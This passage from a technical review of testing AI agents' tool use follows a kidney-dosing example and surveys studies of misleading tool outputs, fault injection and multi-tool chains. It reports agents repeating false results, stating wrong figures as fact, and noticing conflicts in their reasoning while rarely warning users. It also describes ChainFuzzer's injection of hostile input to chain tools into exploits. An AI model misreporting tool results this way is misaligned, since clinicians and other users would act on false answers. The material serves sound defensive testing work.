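The kidney agent can make the same mistake. Suppose its tools returned a clearance of 62.0 from an old sample and 41.3 from today's. If the model writes that Mrs K's clearance today is 62.0, a program that only looks for the number in the tools' output will accept it. With placeholders, the model can make the same error by citing the wrong call. To prevent this, the tool should return the patient, date and unit along with the value, and the code should insert them together, as in "62.0 mL/min (Mrs K, sample of 3 December 2024)". The clinician can then see that the sample is two years old, and a program can compare the date with the one in the request.

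### Wrong conclusions from correct values

The model can still draw the wrong conclusion from a fully labelled value. "Mrs K's clearance is 41.3 mL/min today, so she can have the full dose" contains a correct number with the correct date. If the drug needs a lower dose when clearance is below 45 mL/min, the advice is wrong even though every check on the number passes.

Language models can look for such errors by reading the whole record of a run. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate judge for each aspect of an agent's work. One judge examines the tool calls, including whether the agent interpreted the outputs faithfully. On 59 runs of a research agent, the judges together found 267 of 281 errors that people had marked, while a single general-purpose judge found at most 154. Those totals include poor plans and wasted steps, so they do not show how well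 the judges detect misread results.

For a fixed rule such as a dosing cutoff, the developer can avoid the problem by having code apply the rule. A second tool takes the drug and the unrounded clearance and returns an instruction such as "reduce the dose", which the model only has to pass on. Unit tests can cover values just above and below 45. This approach does not work when the model has to combine several results in its own words, such as in a summary of how Mrs K's kidneys have responded to treatment. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence, describes reliably tracing individual claims through paraphrase, summary and combination as an open problem for long runs.

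## What happens when the agent believes a misleading result?

An answer can match a tool's output exactly and still be wrong if the output is misleading. The tool may have computed a wrong value, or it may have worked correctly while its formatter left out something the model needed to know.

### An archive search that reported 20 of 4,772 documents

*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about a digitised archive of 17,807 historical documents for the Pilsudski Institute in New York. Of these, 4,772 are dated in 1920, but the search tool fetches at most 20, and its output for that year began "Found 20 document(s)". The model has no access to the database or the code, so it could not detect that the other 4,752 were missing from the results.

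Jeffries found four kinds of omission in the system's formatters:

| Kind | What the model read | What the code had done |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Searched the FULL text", with no match | Searched only the first million characters |
| Completeness | "Found 20 document(s)" | Fetched 20 of 4,772 |
| Uncertainty | "page 8 of 14" | Estimated the page from the match's position in the text |
| Provenance | "Document [1064]" | Printed a document number that is also the number of an unrelated page scan |

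These omissions could mislead real users. Seven of the archive's documents contain words that first appear after the millionth character, so the tool would report those words as absent. Nearly every document number was also a valid scan number, so when the agent once cited a document number as a scan, the reference worked but led to the wrong item. A reviewer caught the unlabelled page estimate before release.

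To measure the effect of the wording, Jeffries wrote 40 cases, ten of each kind, with two versions of every tool result. One version had the misleading wording and the other stated the missing facts. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered both versions of every case five times, for a total of 1,200 runs. An answer counted as an overclaim if the database contradicted it or the evidence could not support it. Eight cases served to refine the grading, and the other 32 gave these results:

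| Kind | Overclaims with misleading wording | Overclaims with clear wording |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 100% | 8% |
| Completeness | 62% | 0% |
| Uncertainty | 100% | 20% |
| Provenance | 100% | 94% |

The 62% understates the problem with the count because the grading rules penalised only claims about the whole archive. They accepted "the search found 20 documents", which would also mislead a user who wants to know how many documents there are. Some of the remaining errors with estimates came from a second page number on the same line, which the code derived from the first estimate but labelled less clearly.

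Clear wording barely helped with identifiers. The user asked for a scan number and the output contained none, but only 7 of 120 answers to the clear version pointed this out. The repair was also smaller than the others. In Jeffries's printed example, it changes "[1064]" to "[doc:1064]", whereas the repaired scope message includes an explicit instruction not to say that the word is absent. Jeffries concludes that code has to enforce the difference between identifiers. The tool that opens scans could, for instance, reject any identifier that starts with "doc:".

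Because the clear versions combine facts with instructions, the experiment does not show how much the facts alone would achieve. The agents also had only one tool result and could not make further calls, whereas a working agent could. The cases came from known defects, so the rates do not show how often formatters mislead in general.

### Why a second model does not catch the error

Many developers have another model check the agent's answer against the tool's output. Jeffries tested this by writing one false answer for each case, such as "The archive contains exactly 20 documents" from 1920, and showing it to three verifier models with the misleading and clear versions of the output. In cases about scope, completeness and uncertainty, the verifiers accepted the false answer in all 90 trials with the misleading wording and rejected it in all 90 with the clear wording. For identifiers, the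 clear wording reduced acceptances only from 18 to 14 out of 30.

The verifiers were doing what the prompt asked, which was to judge whether the output supported the answer. Jeffries therefore took 46 false answers that agents had really written about scope and completeness, and varied both the question and the evidence. Two verifiers judged each answer:

| Question to the verifier | Accepted, with the tool's output only | Accepted, with the missing facts added |
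|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

A verifier therefore needs information that the agent lacked, and it must be told to check correctness. Ordinary code that compares an answer with a tool's output has the same limit. For example, Basu's signed receipts can confirm that a search returned 20 documents, but not that the archive holds only 20.

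### Testing a formatter

A formatter test compares the text the model reads with what the code did. Jeffries published a prompt that has a coding agent do this for a whole codebase. The agent lists every formatter and looks in each one for anything the code knows but the text omits or misstates:

- how much the tool searched
- whether it cut the list of results
- whether a value is an estimate
- where an identifier comes from and what a reader could confuse it with

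For every finding, the agent quotes the text, explains what the code really does, and states what a model would wrongly conclude.

Two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, each rediscovered the two defects still in the archive's software. Together they reported twelve more that Jeffries had not known about. Using the prompt also turned up defects in two popular open-source agents. In OpenClaw, a tool reported messages as "not found" when they were older than the period it had searched, and the project has accepted a fix. In Hermes, a file search cut long lines at 500 characters without indicating that text was missing. Rediscovering the archive's defects is weak evidence because the people who wrote the prompt already knew about them, but the results from other projects suggest that such defects take little effort to find.

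Once a team knows about a defect, it can write an ordinary unit test to stop it from coming back:

```python
def test_cut_list_is_visible():
    complete = format_results(documents=TWENTY, total=20)
    cut = format_results(documents=TWENTY, total=4772)
    assert complete != cut
    assert "4772" in cut
```

The test formats the same 20 documents twice, once as the complete result and once as part of a longer list. If both texts are the same, no model can tell the two situations apart. One of the archive's formatters received only the fetched documents, so it could not print the total. Writing this test would have exposed the problem, because the developer would have had no total to pass in.

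The same idea works for the kidney agent. The text should differ whenever two situations should lead a clinician to different conclusions. For example, if the calculator replaces an overweight patient's actual weight with an adjusted one, the text should give the adjusted weight.

### From a broken calculator to false search results

A formatter test does not detect a wrong value. To learn whether an agent would detect one, researchers inject faults into tasks the agent can normally do and compare its answers with the known correct answers.

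In 2024, Sun and colleagues tested how five models respond to a broken calculator. They generated 300 arithmetic problems with three numbers, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and gave the models results with a wrong digit, a wrong order of magnitude or a flipped sign. Most models often copied the wrong result, sometimes with an invented justification, and were much less accurate than without a calculator. Warning GPT-3.5 that the tool can make mistakes raised its accuracy from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step. The warning helped GPT-4 less, raising its accuracy from 86% to 89%.

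When the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's result, GPT-4 judged at least 91% of results correctly with every prompt. The smaller models tended to reject correct results too when given a warning. All the models were worse at spotting errors in answers above a million. Detection depended more on how many characters had changed than on the size of the numerical error. In a dose calculator, models may therefore miss a single wrong leading digit, which can matter most.

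Two years later, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three kinds of tool. For web search, they rewrote the results for 418 factual questions so that they supported a plausible wrong answer, such as naming Olaf Scholz as Germany's current chancellor. For a tool that summarises documents, they replaced one main claim with a false one. For a tool that runs code, they multiplied or divided each number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and flipped the sign in half of the 300 problems. The averages were:

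| Tool | Correct without the tool | Repeated the false result | Repeated it on questions they could answer without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column is the best evidence of over-trust, because a model that does not know an answer has good reason to use the tool's. The models differed widely on code. GPT-5.4-mini solved 93.1% of the problems alone but repeated the false result on 49.1% of those, while Muse-Glimmer-30B repeated it on only 4.7% of the problems it could solve alone. Four larger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, took a shorter search test with 90 questions. They repeated the false answer in 49–59% of all cases, and in 33–40% of cases where they had answered correctly without searching. All four have successors, so these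 rates may be out of date.

When the search results replaced the correct answer with an absurd one from an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, the models still repeated it 12.6% of the time.

Many models detected a problem but rarely warned the user. Qwen3-235B-Think repeated false code results in 173 runs. Its final reasoning mentioned a conflict in 96% of those runs and the correct value in 64%, but its answer included a warning in only 7%. Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false result from search or code included a warning, and most of those came from a single model.

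How a result reaches a model also affects whether the model repeats it. Six models repeated 40.2% of false code results when they came from a tool, but only 1.8% when the same numbers were in the user's message. The two setups differed in other ways, such as whether the model could call tools, so the tool's authority may not explain the whole gap. Still, a test that pastes false numbers into a chat would greatly overstate a model's scepticism about tool results.

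Other studies find lower rates for some tasks. *ToolGate* (2026) reports 309 cases in which a model that answers questions about images had the right answer before a tool gave it a wrong one. The model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%).

### Is a misleading tool worse than none?

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, compared three versions of the same agent, which differed only in what the tools returned. One received faithful results, one received misleading results, and one received no evidence at all:

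| Model and task | Faithful results | No evidence | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, questions that need several searches | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o, the same kind of question | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, school maths with a calculator | 83 | 52 | 14 |

The first two rows score how closely the words of the agent's answer match those of the correct answer, and the third gives the percentage of correct answers. In every row, the agent scored lower with the misleading tool than with no tool. The calculator's whole-number results were off by about 10%, and it returned the same wrong result whenever the agent repeated a calculation. The calculator test had only 100 problems, and all the models are old, so the exact scores matter less than their order.

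A single misleading result did less damage. When only the first search was misleading and later ones were faithful, Qwen2.5-7B's score recovered to 39.1. A dose calculator with a wrong constant is closer to the case where misleading results persist, since later calls won't correct the error.

### When following the tool is the best policy

Trusting an imperfect tool can still be sensible. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave agents a graph neural network, a trained program that predicts a scientific paper's subject partly from its citation links. The network makes real mistakes, so they did not need to inject any. An agent based on Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the network for 97.6–99.2% of papers, depending on how similar the subjects of linked papers were. The agent could also request a score that flags likely errors, but in 83% of cases its only call was for the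 prediction.

Agreement with the network rose from 60% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 97% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 98% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Wang and Vemuri conclude that stronger models defer more, but most of the increase is between the two smallest models, and all three are very small by current standards. Two models from other developers, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, agreed with the network only 53% and 60% of the time.

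To measure how much accuracy this deference loses, Wang and Vemuri compare the deferring agent with an ideal selector that always picks a correct answer if any of their agents found one. On papers whose neighbours mostly shared their subject, the agent was right 71% of the time and the selector 93%. The comparison is harsh because the deferring agent lacked a tool for looking up the subjects of neighbouring papers, and an agent with that tool reached 81%. Without any tool, the same model was right on only 16–42% of papers, compared with 30–71% for the network, so following the network was better on average than relying on its own judgement. Mistral and OLMo, which departed from the network more often, were right on 32% and 36% of papers where the network alone scored 49%.

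The researchers also tried to predict when the network would be wrong, using its confidence and several facts about the neighbouring papers. Their simple rule helped on some papers and hurt on others, with no overall gain. They estimate that even the best rule based on those signals would recover at most about a third of the possible improvement.

### Which faults mislead an agent most

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) compared nine kinds of fault in 2,100 runs with four models. The agents worked with real files and databases on 30 tasks that each had another route to the answer. They stated a wrong answer as fact most often when results were cut short but looked complete, in 38.3% of runs. When the system denied access to a file, they did so in 15.3% of runs and honestly reported failure in 78.1%. Sethi and colleagues likewise found that agents report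 a failure honestly if the tool signals it.

In one example, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them correctly but reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The 38.3% probably understates the danger of such results, because in more than a quarter of the runs with this fault, there was nothing to cut, so the result didn't change.

To check that the content of the result caused the errors, Kaynar and colleagues kept the task and the tool the same and changed only what the tool returned. The agent stated wrong answers as fact in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data, and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit message that the data was unavailable.

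An instruction never to invent values reduced such answers from 17.3% to 13.7% over all faults, but it did not help with partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. A separate monitoring program checked the agent's figures against the tools' outputs and redid some of its sums. It lowered the rate for partial data only to 32.1%, because the rows that arrived did add up to $32,000. When the researchers removed the agent's written reasoning, the rate for partial data rose from 38% to 52%.

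### Did the agent have a chance to notice?

A high rate of repeated errors can mean that an agent ignored contrary evidence or that it never saw any. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, separate the two. They used simulated airline and shop tasks from the same family of customer-service benchmarks as the gates described earlier, with four kinds of fault:

- **Return date:** A reservation shows a return flight earlier than the outbound flight.
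- **Payment type:** A record shows the wrong type of payment next to the correct payment identifier.
- **Item option:** An order shows the wrong version of a product, and the product record allows the agent to work out the right one.
- **Suppressed change:** The tool reports that it has changed a reservation but leaves it as it was. Reading the reservation again reveals this.

The researchers prepared 120 cases, 30 of each kind. For every case, they confirmed that an agent could find valid contrary evidence through its normal tools before it had to use the false information. Valid evidence had to concern the same record, come from a source at least as authoritative as the false result, and be enough to contradict it. They then tested five models in 1,191 runs with a fault. They introduced a fault only in tasks the model could complete without one.

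The main analysis uses one run for each model and case. In the runs where agents had contrary evidence in time, this is how often they still acted on the false information or repeated it:

| Fault | Runs with evidence in time | Accepted the false result anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Return date | 149 | 149 (100%) |
| Payment type | 150 | 89 (59%) |
| Item option | 25 | 15 (60%) |
| Suppressed change | 57 | 17 (30%) |

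(The row for item options leaves out control cases and runs the researchers could not classify.) Every model accepted the self-contradictory itinerary, in which the passenger flies home before leaving, every time.

With the suppressed change, agents accepted the false confirmation in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of those runs, they never saw contrary evidence. In 27, they saw it only after they had first used the false information, for example after telling the customer that the flight had changed. Only in the remaining 17 did they disregard evidence they already had. In the other 84, they did not check in time, which calls for a different remedy.

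DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted the false confirmation in all 30 of its runs and never reread the reservation in time. GPT-5.6 Luna always had the evidence in time and accepted the false confirmation in only one of 29 runs. Because DeepSeek never had the evidence in time, its runs can't be used to measure its willingness to ignore evidence.

A small cue in the interface can affect whether agents check a result. When He and colleagues removed a prompt to read the reservation back, agents read it back in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and accepted the false confirmation in all 115, up from 76. A developer can put such a cue in the tool's output, or have the tool's code read the record and return what it finds.

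Late evidence often changed what the agent said, but not what it had already done. In 26 of the 27 cases where the evidence came late, the agent no longer endorsed the false confirmation by the end. Of the 17 agents that had disregarded timely evidence, 14 still endorsed the false confirmation. A test should therefore record separately whether the agent avoided the error, later withdrew the claim, and repaired any damage.

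Scoring such runs automatically is difficult. A language model given a description of each fault and its evidence found the exact step at which the agent first relied on the false information in only 49% of cases. In 16 of 20 faulty runs where the agent had not accepted the false result, the model wrongly reported that the agent had.

### Should a model follow its tools or doubt them?

Developers want a model to prefer a tool's fresh result to its own memory, and they often score it on doing so. Soni's ToolFailBench, for example, marks a model as correct when it repeats a false share price from a tool. Preferring tool results also leads the model to repeat false search results. The model cannot follow a rule such as "trust the tool when it is right", because it cannot distinguish right results from wrong ones.

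Yang and colleagues tried several ways of making models more sceptical. The first three rows here are averages over six models, and the last two are for Qwen3-30B, which the researchers trained further:

| Change, tested on web search | Correct with true results | Repeated false results |
|---|---|---|
| No change (six models) | 94.2% | 75.4% |
| Prompt to compare results with prior knowledge | 90.9% | 67.6% |
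| Prompt to verify conflicting results with more calls | 94.2% | 70.0% |
| No change (Qwen3-30B) | 92.8% | 83.1% |
| Training that prefers resisting false results | 91.1% | 78.4% |

The prompt to compare results with prior knowledge made models more sceptical of true results as well as false ones. The prompt to verify did not reduce accuracy, but most of the problem remained. Labelling the search results as having low reliability reduced repetition to 70.3%. No further training method that Yang and colleagues tried lowered the rate by more than 4.7 percentage points.

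The models' internal activations carried more information about whether a result was true than their answers did. In three open models, a simple classifier could almost always tell from the activations whether a code result was true or false, though the flipped signs may have made this easier. Adjusting the activations during a run made Qwen3-30B more sceptical and more accurate, but the other two models became more sceptical with little gain in accuracy.

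A model can reasonably doubt a result only if it has some evidence to judge it by, such as a contradiction within the result, a second source, a warning in the tool's output, or an answer it can work out itself. When a tool reports a two-year-old creatinine of 0.8 as Mrs K's latest result, without a date, the model has none of these. Asking it to be careful cannot help, and rerunning the deterministic tool would return the same value, so the remedy is to fix the tool or have it print the date.

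When a model can do a sum itself, the value of doubting a tool's answer depends on how reliable the tool is. Suppose a well-tested calculator is wrong once in 10,000 requests and the model's own arithmetic is wrong once in 100. Over a million requests, a model that always used the calculator's answer would make about 100 errors, and one that always preferred its own would make about 10,000. When the two answers disagree, the calculator is right about 99% of the time. If the calculator instead came from an unknown server and was wrong one time in ten, the model would be right in about ten of every eleven disagreements. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they had an agent reject search results that changed on a repeated query. This helped one model but harmed another, and they think the benefit depends on how well the model can answer without the rejected evidence.

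An agent that finds a disagreement can show the clinician both numbers without deciding which is right, and the surrounding code can log the case. If a calculator used 0.58 instead of 0.85 for women, its results would differ from the model's arithmetic for nearly every woman and almost no men, so a developer who read the log would soon see that the fault is in the tool.

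## What goes wrong when several tools are combined?

Every tool in a sequence can return a correct result while the final answer is wrong. The fault is in what passes from one tool to the next, or in a step the agent left out. Unit tests miss both because each one gives a single tool its inputs and checks only that tool's output.

### Three correct tools and a wrong dose

Suppose Mrs K comes into hospital after three days of vomiting, and a clinician asks the agent for the dose of a drug that leaves the body through the kidneys. The agent makes three calls:

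1. The laboratory lookup returns her latest creatinine, 1.2 mg/dL, from a sample taken three weeks ago.
2. The kidney calculator returns a clearance of 41.3 mL/min.
3. The dosing table (invented for this example) lists half the usual dose for a clearance from 30 up to 45, and no drug at all below 30. It returns "half dose".

All three results are correct, but the vomiting has dehydrated Mrs K and her kidneys are failing. A sample taken today would show a creatinine of 2.4. The calculator would then return 20.7, and the table would return "do not give". Even 20.7 would be too high if her creatinine is still rising, because the formula assumes a stable level.

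The lookup returned the sample's date, but the calculator has no argument for one, so the date is lost at the first hand-off. Limiting the sample's age might not help. A three-week-old sample is acceptable for a patient whose health has not changed, and a 90-day limit would allow this call. The agent needs to compare the sample's date with the day Mrs K fell ill, but that day is recorded in the admission notes, which none of the three tools reads.

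*RITE* (2026) studies silent tool errors in online-shopping agents, where a tool's output fits the schema but is wrong. Its seven kinds of error include out-of-date values. Here, though, the lookup correctly returns the patient's latest result, so only a test of the whole chain can expose the problem. The developer sets up a mock patient who fell ill yesterday and whose last sample is three weeks old. The test passes if the agent asks for a new blood test and gives no dose.

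### Other faults between correct tools

Tools often use different names or units for the same thing. *Domain-Grounded Tool Orchestration for LLM-Guided Scientific Analysis* (Lee, Jourdain and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for analysing airflow simulations. In one run, the model called a tool with the field name "Pressure", but the dataset used the name `p`, so the call returned nothing.

The same system had a subtler mismatch. The simulation divides the space around a wing into small cells and shares them among many processors. Each processor saves its own cells plus copies of its neighbours' border cells, which is normal and correct. A program that joins the files without removing these copies counts the border cells twice. At one time step, the joined data had 117,503 cells instead of 90,892, and the duplicates produced false features along the joins.

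The order of calls can matter even if every call succeeds. On the same wing, a tool that finds the peaks, low points and saddles in the air pressure returned 342 points from the raw data and 213 after another tool had smoothed out the smallest fluctuations. Both counts are right for the data supplied, but someone who asks for the dominant features needs the smoothing first.

Data can also change between two calls. Mansoor and colleagues call it a stale conflict when an agent reads a record, someone else changes it, and the agent acts on what it read. An agent might read Mrs K's list of medicines, and a doctor might stop one of them just before the agent renews them all. A common remedy is a conditional write, in which the agent's request includes the version of the list that it read. If the list has changed since, the service refuses the request and the agent has to read the list again.

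A retry can repeat an action even when both tools involved work as documented. For example, if a search of sent mail runs a few minutes behind, an agent may miss the email it just sent and send it again. If a batch request to insert ten rows times out after five, repeating the whole request duplicates the first five. Li counts a duplicate even if the agent later undoes it, because a customer refunded for a double charge still paid twice for a while.

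### Turning a manual into checks

Organisations often have written procedures that state which steps must come first. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, turn such manuals into tests that a program can run on an agent's record of tool calls. One manual covers buying office equipment. If a monitor is in stock, the agent must have a warehouse worker fetch it, and it may order a new one only if there is none. For a request where the monitor is in stock, the checks include:

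- `check_inventory` must come before `assign_warehouse_picker`.
- The agent must not call `create_purchase_order`.

A language model, GPT-5.4, writes these checks and may get them wrong, so MANTRA has it describe the same part of the manual again in a different form. This second version, the world model, lists what must be true before each tool may run and what the tool changes. A solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, then compares the two versions. It looks for a sequence of up to 16 calls that passes every check but breaks a condition in the world model, which suggests a check is missing. It also looks for a sequence that the world model allows but a single check rejects, which suggests the check is too strict. The language model repairs whichever version seems wrong, for up to five rounds.

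Of the 703 generated tasks, 285 remained after this process and a final review by hand. They cover six domains: company purchasing, airline cabin safety, three kinds of customer service, and a doctor's job in a video game. The longest manual has 16,644 words and comes with 148 tools.

Anand and colleagues ran every task five times with six mostly small models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models failed 10,895 checks:

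| Why the check failed | Share |
|---|---|
| No call matched a required tool and its arguments | 58% |
| An ordering rule referred to a call that never happened | 18% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 20% |
| The right calls came in the wrong order | 2% |
| None of several permitted alternatives happened | 1% |

The first two rows make up 76%, and Anand and colleagues conclude that agents mostly fail by leaving out calls. The calls they left out most often were lookups, such as `check_inventory` and a tool that shows a product's details. In one task, a customer wants to swap an item in an order. The best model, Qwen3.6, made six lookups, found that the order could no longer be changed, and left it alone. In all five attempts, two smaller models looked up the order and immediately changed it.

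The 76% in the first row mixes skipped steps with misread inputs, because a call with the wrong arguments also counts as missing. The figures count checks rather than runs, and one skipped lookup can fail several checks. Wrong order may look rare partly because a check can only fail that way if the agent made both calls.

Anand and colleagues attribute Qwen3.6's success to a habit of reading before writing. Their simplest measure of that habit is how often an agent changes something before looking anything up. In the retail tasks, this rate was 0% for Qwen3.6 and for two weaker models, so a single lookup is evidently not enough. The number of lookups distinguishes the models better. In successful retail attempts, Qwen3.6 averaged 4.13 and the others averaged 1.84 to 2.56.

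The same model wrote the checks and the world model, so it could have made the same mistake in both, and their agreement does not prove that either matches the manual. The reviewers found no such case, but they found checks that were too narrow. One check required the agent to feed a diabetic patient cookies, because the part of the manual used for that task omitted a list of other suitable foods. A hospital using this method would need a clinician to read the checks.

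### Finding the sequences that tools allow

Unlike MANTRA, which needs a manual, *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the tools' code. It looks for security faults that arise when one tool's output reaches another. In a typical case, an agent searches the web for a software fix, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they let a stranger's code run on the user's machine.

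ChainFuzzer works in four stages:

1. It finds the tools that could do damage, such as those that run code or query a database, and keeps those whose inputs can reach the dangerous operation.
2. It works backwards to find tools that could supply those inputs. The link is direct if one tool returns a web address and the next accepts one. It is indirect if one tool saves a file that another later reads. A language model discards sequences that make no sense as a task.
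3. It writes a request meant to lead the agent through the sequence, runs it, and compares the actual calls with the intended ones. If the agent strays, for example because a file it needs does not exist yet, a model revises the request. The request is ready once the agent has followed the sequence five times in a row.
4. It introduces hostile input near the start and checks whether that input has a harmful effect at the end.

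The researchers tested 20 popular open-source agents with 998 tools in total. ChainFuzzer extracted 2,388 sequences and found working requests for 2,213. It confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 agents, and 302 of those vulnerabilities (83%) needed more than one tool. The researchers checked 200 of the extracted sequences by hand, and 183 were entirely correct.

Testing single tools can still help, despite the 83% figure. Only 199 tools could do damage, so some of the 365 vulnerabilities must share a tool, and a better check inside that tool might fix several at once. The requests also spell out each step, so they show that a sequence is possible, but not that ordinary users will trigger it. Even so, the agents followed the intended sequence in only 27% of runs until ChainFuzzer revised the requests, which raised the rate to 95%.

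ChainFuzzer would not detect Mrs K's old creatinine, because it tests for security faults, not wrong answers. Its map of connections would still be useful in a hospital, where a developer could use it to list every sequence that ends in a drug order and test whether the patient, date and unit arrive intact at each step. Code coverage does not provide such a list because, as Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, it does not capture the paths an agent takes through its tools.

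### Plausible errors in a clinical analysis

Some agents write their own code to connect the steps. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on data from a published study of 7,802 eyes treated for an age-related disease of the retina. The original analysis code was public and served as a reference for each step. The agent only proposed research questions in nine of the 27 runs, planned and carried out the analysis in another nine, and received a detailed plan in the last nine.

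The agent first had to select the right eyes to analyze. For the main outcome, the time until vision reached a given level, the reference analysis used 5,978 eyes. Seven of the nine runs in which the agent made its own plan used 5,794. Six of those seven came from the agent's chat and coding modes, and Wu and colleagues traced their missing eyes to a strict inequality that excluded the boundary value, which the reference included. The code ran without an error, and the estimated median time was about two years with either set of eyes. Repeating the analysis did not help, because all six runs made the same mistake.

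Other errors concerned timing. One run divided the follow-up period into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949, which made the faulty analysis look better than the correct one. The model's concordance, which measures how well it ranks patients by when the outcome occurs (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.749 to 0.867. The same run reported that patients with better vision at the start kept good vision for a shorter time, when in fact they kept it longer, and the agent wrote a confident explanation for the false result.

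The detailed plan fixed most of the selection errors. Seven of the eight runs that finished with it used 5,978 eyes. But all eight included the number of injections in the statistical model, although the plan excluded it and explained why.

This evidence comes from one model on one dataset, and the reference had weaknesses too, such as violated statistical assumptions. Still, tests of the statistical routines could not have caught the selection error, because those routines correctly analysed the eyes they received. A test of the selection code could catch it with a few invented patients, including one exactly on the boundary. Comparing row counts after each step would have exposed the timing error, but only if somebody knew roughly how many rows to expect.

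### Offering only validated tools

Lee and colleagues avoid generated code. Their agent has a fixed set of expert-written tools and a short reference file, which they call an ontology. The ontology links each question to suitable tools. For example, its entry on flow separation, where air stops following the surface of a wing, lists the measurements that reveal it, the tools that produce them and what to examine next. For some goals, the ontology also gives the order of the steps.

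They argue, based on the design, that this deals with three of four common kinds of error in generated scripts. The model cannot call a function that does not exist or leave out the internal steps of a prewritten tool. Missing settings are less of a problem because the tools have defaults and look up field names, though the failed request for "Pressure" shows that this did not always work. The fourth kind is a wrong strategy, which is still possible because the model can choose an analysis that runs without errors but answers a different question from the one asked.

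The ontology is supposed to narrow that last category, but an experiment with GPT-4o-mini found no sign that it did. The model selected tools equally well with or without the ontology. The ontology did help the model interpret results. On 34 questions about what a result meant, accuracy rose from 41% to 91% when the prompt included the one relevant fact, but only to 56% when a lookup returned the whole ontology. Without help, for instance, the model described both separated and smooth flow as turbulent.

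The experiment measured which tools the model selected, so it may have missed errors in their order. It also used a small, old model. The ontology guides the model's plan but does not enforce it, and the model plans freely when the ontology does not cover a question. A developer who needs a step to come first should therefore enforce that in code, as the gates on single calls do.

*Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a numerical example of a wrong strategy. The system it describes estimates how likely a structure is to fail. Language models describe the problem in a fixed format, choose a type of method and write the code that calls a validated solver, always in the same order, and an ordinary program runs the solver. All 20 test problems ran to completion. The median error in the probability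 of failure was 3.8%, compared with 76.6% when a language model answered directly without tools.

For one bridge girder, however, the system chose a method that treats the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions as flat, although it was strongly curved. The solver returned a reliability index of 3.03 instead of 2.00, which means a failure probability of about 0.1% instead of 2.3%. Nothing in the output looked wrong, and even the unaided language model came closer. The system offers a more accurate method after such a calculation, but the user has to accept the offer.

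### Fixed workflows and model-chosen sequences

A fixed workflow is a sequence of calls that a developer has coded. For Mrs K, the code would fetch her latest creatinine and the date she fell ill, stop if the sample was taken before that date, and otherwise calculate the clearance and look up the dose. The model would only identify the patient and the drug. This program has so few paths that a developer can test them all. It also cannot skip a lookup, which was the most common failure in MANTRA.

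*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026), which applies a fixed workflow to customs codes, reports practitioners' argument that fixed workflows vary less, cost less to control and are easier to debug when the stages of a task are stable and known in advance. Some finance tasks fit that description. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) found that agents had less trouble with mathematics than with finding the right files, following rules on names and locations, and delivering the output. More prescriptive instructions generally improved accuracy.

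A fixed workflow handles only the cases its developer foresaw. If a clinician asks why Mrs K's potassium has risen since her tablets changed, the dosing workflow cannot answer. An agent that chooses its own sequence can look up the dates of the tablets, compare the blood results around them and decide what to check next. Lee and colleagues had one prompt that needed tools from two fields of analysis, which nobody had connected in advance. A model running on their own hardware picked a suitable sequence from 38 tools at the first attempt, although the calls then needed two technical fixes.

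A workflow also repeats its developer's mistakes. If the developer forgets to compare the sample's date with the start of the illness, every patient in Mrs K's position gets the wrong dose. A model given the admission notes might detect the problem in some cases.

Several recent systems use a model to discover a sequence and then fix it:

- *Compiled AI* (2026) has a model write the workflow once. The result then runs as ordinary code, after checks on its security, syntax, execution and accuracy.
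- *FlowScout* (2026) extracts the most common sequence of tools from records of successful tasks, and improves it by adding, removing and changing steps.
- *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) turns an agent's proven runs into fixed workflows that need no model at all. It also describes a hybrid in which a model only interprets or classifies at certain steps. It rates work that agents direct as about 50% deterministic and the hybrid as about 90%.

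A workflow extracted from successful runs may leave out a necessary check. For example, an agent that never checks when a patient fell ill will still give the right dose to everyone whose kidney function has not changed. If most of the recorded patients were stable, the sequence without this check will look as successful as the safer one. Before making such a sequence permanent, a developer should compare it with the written procedure and test it on patients for whom each missing step would matter.

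A hospital can use both approaches by giving the agent the dosing workflow as a single tool. The model then decides only whether a request is about dosing, and a structural test can check that decision. For other questions, the model can still combine read-only lookups as it chooses. The tool that orders drugs should accept a dose only from the workflow, because otherwise the model could put together its own sequence of calls and skip the check on the sample's date.

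## What does a passing test suite guarantee?

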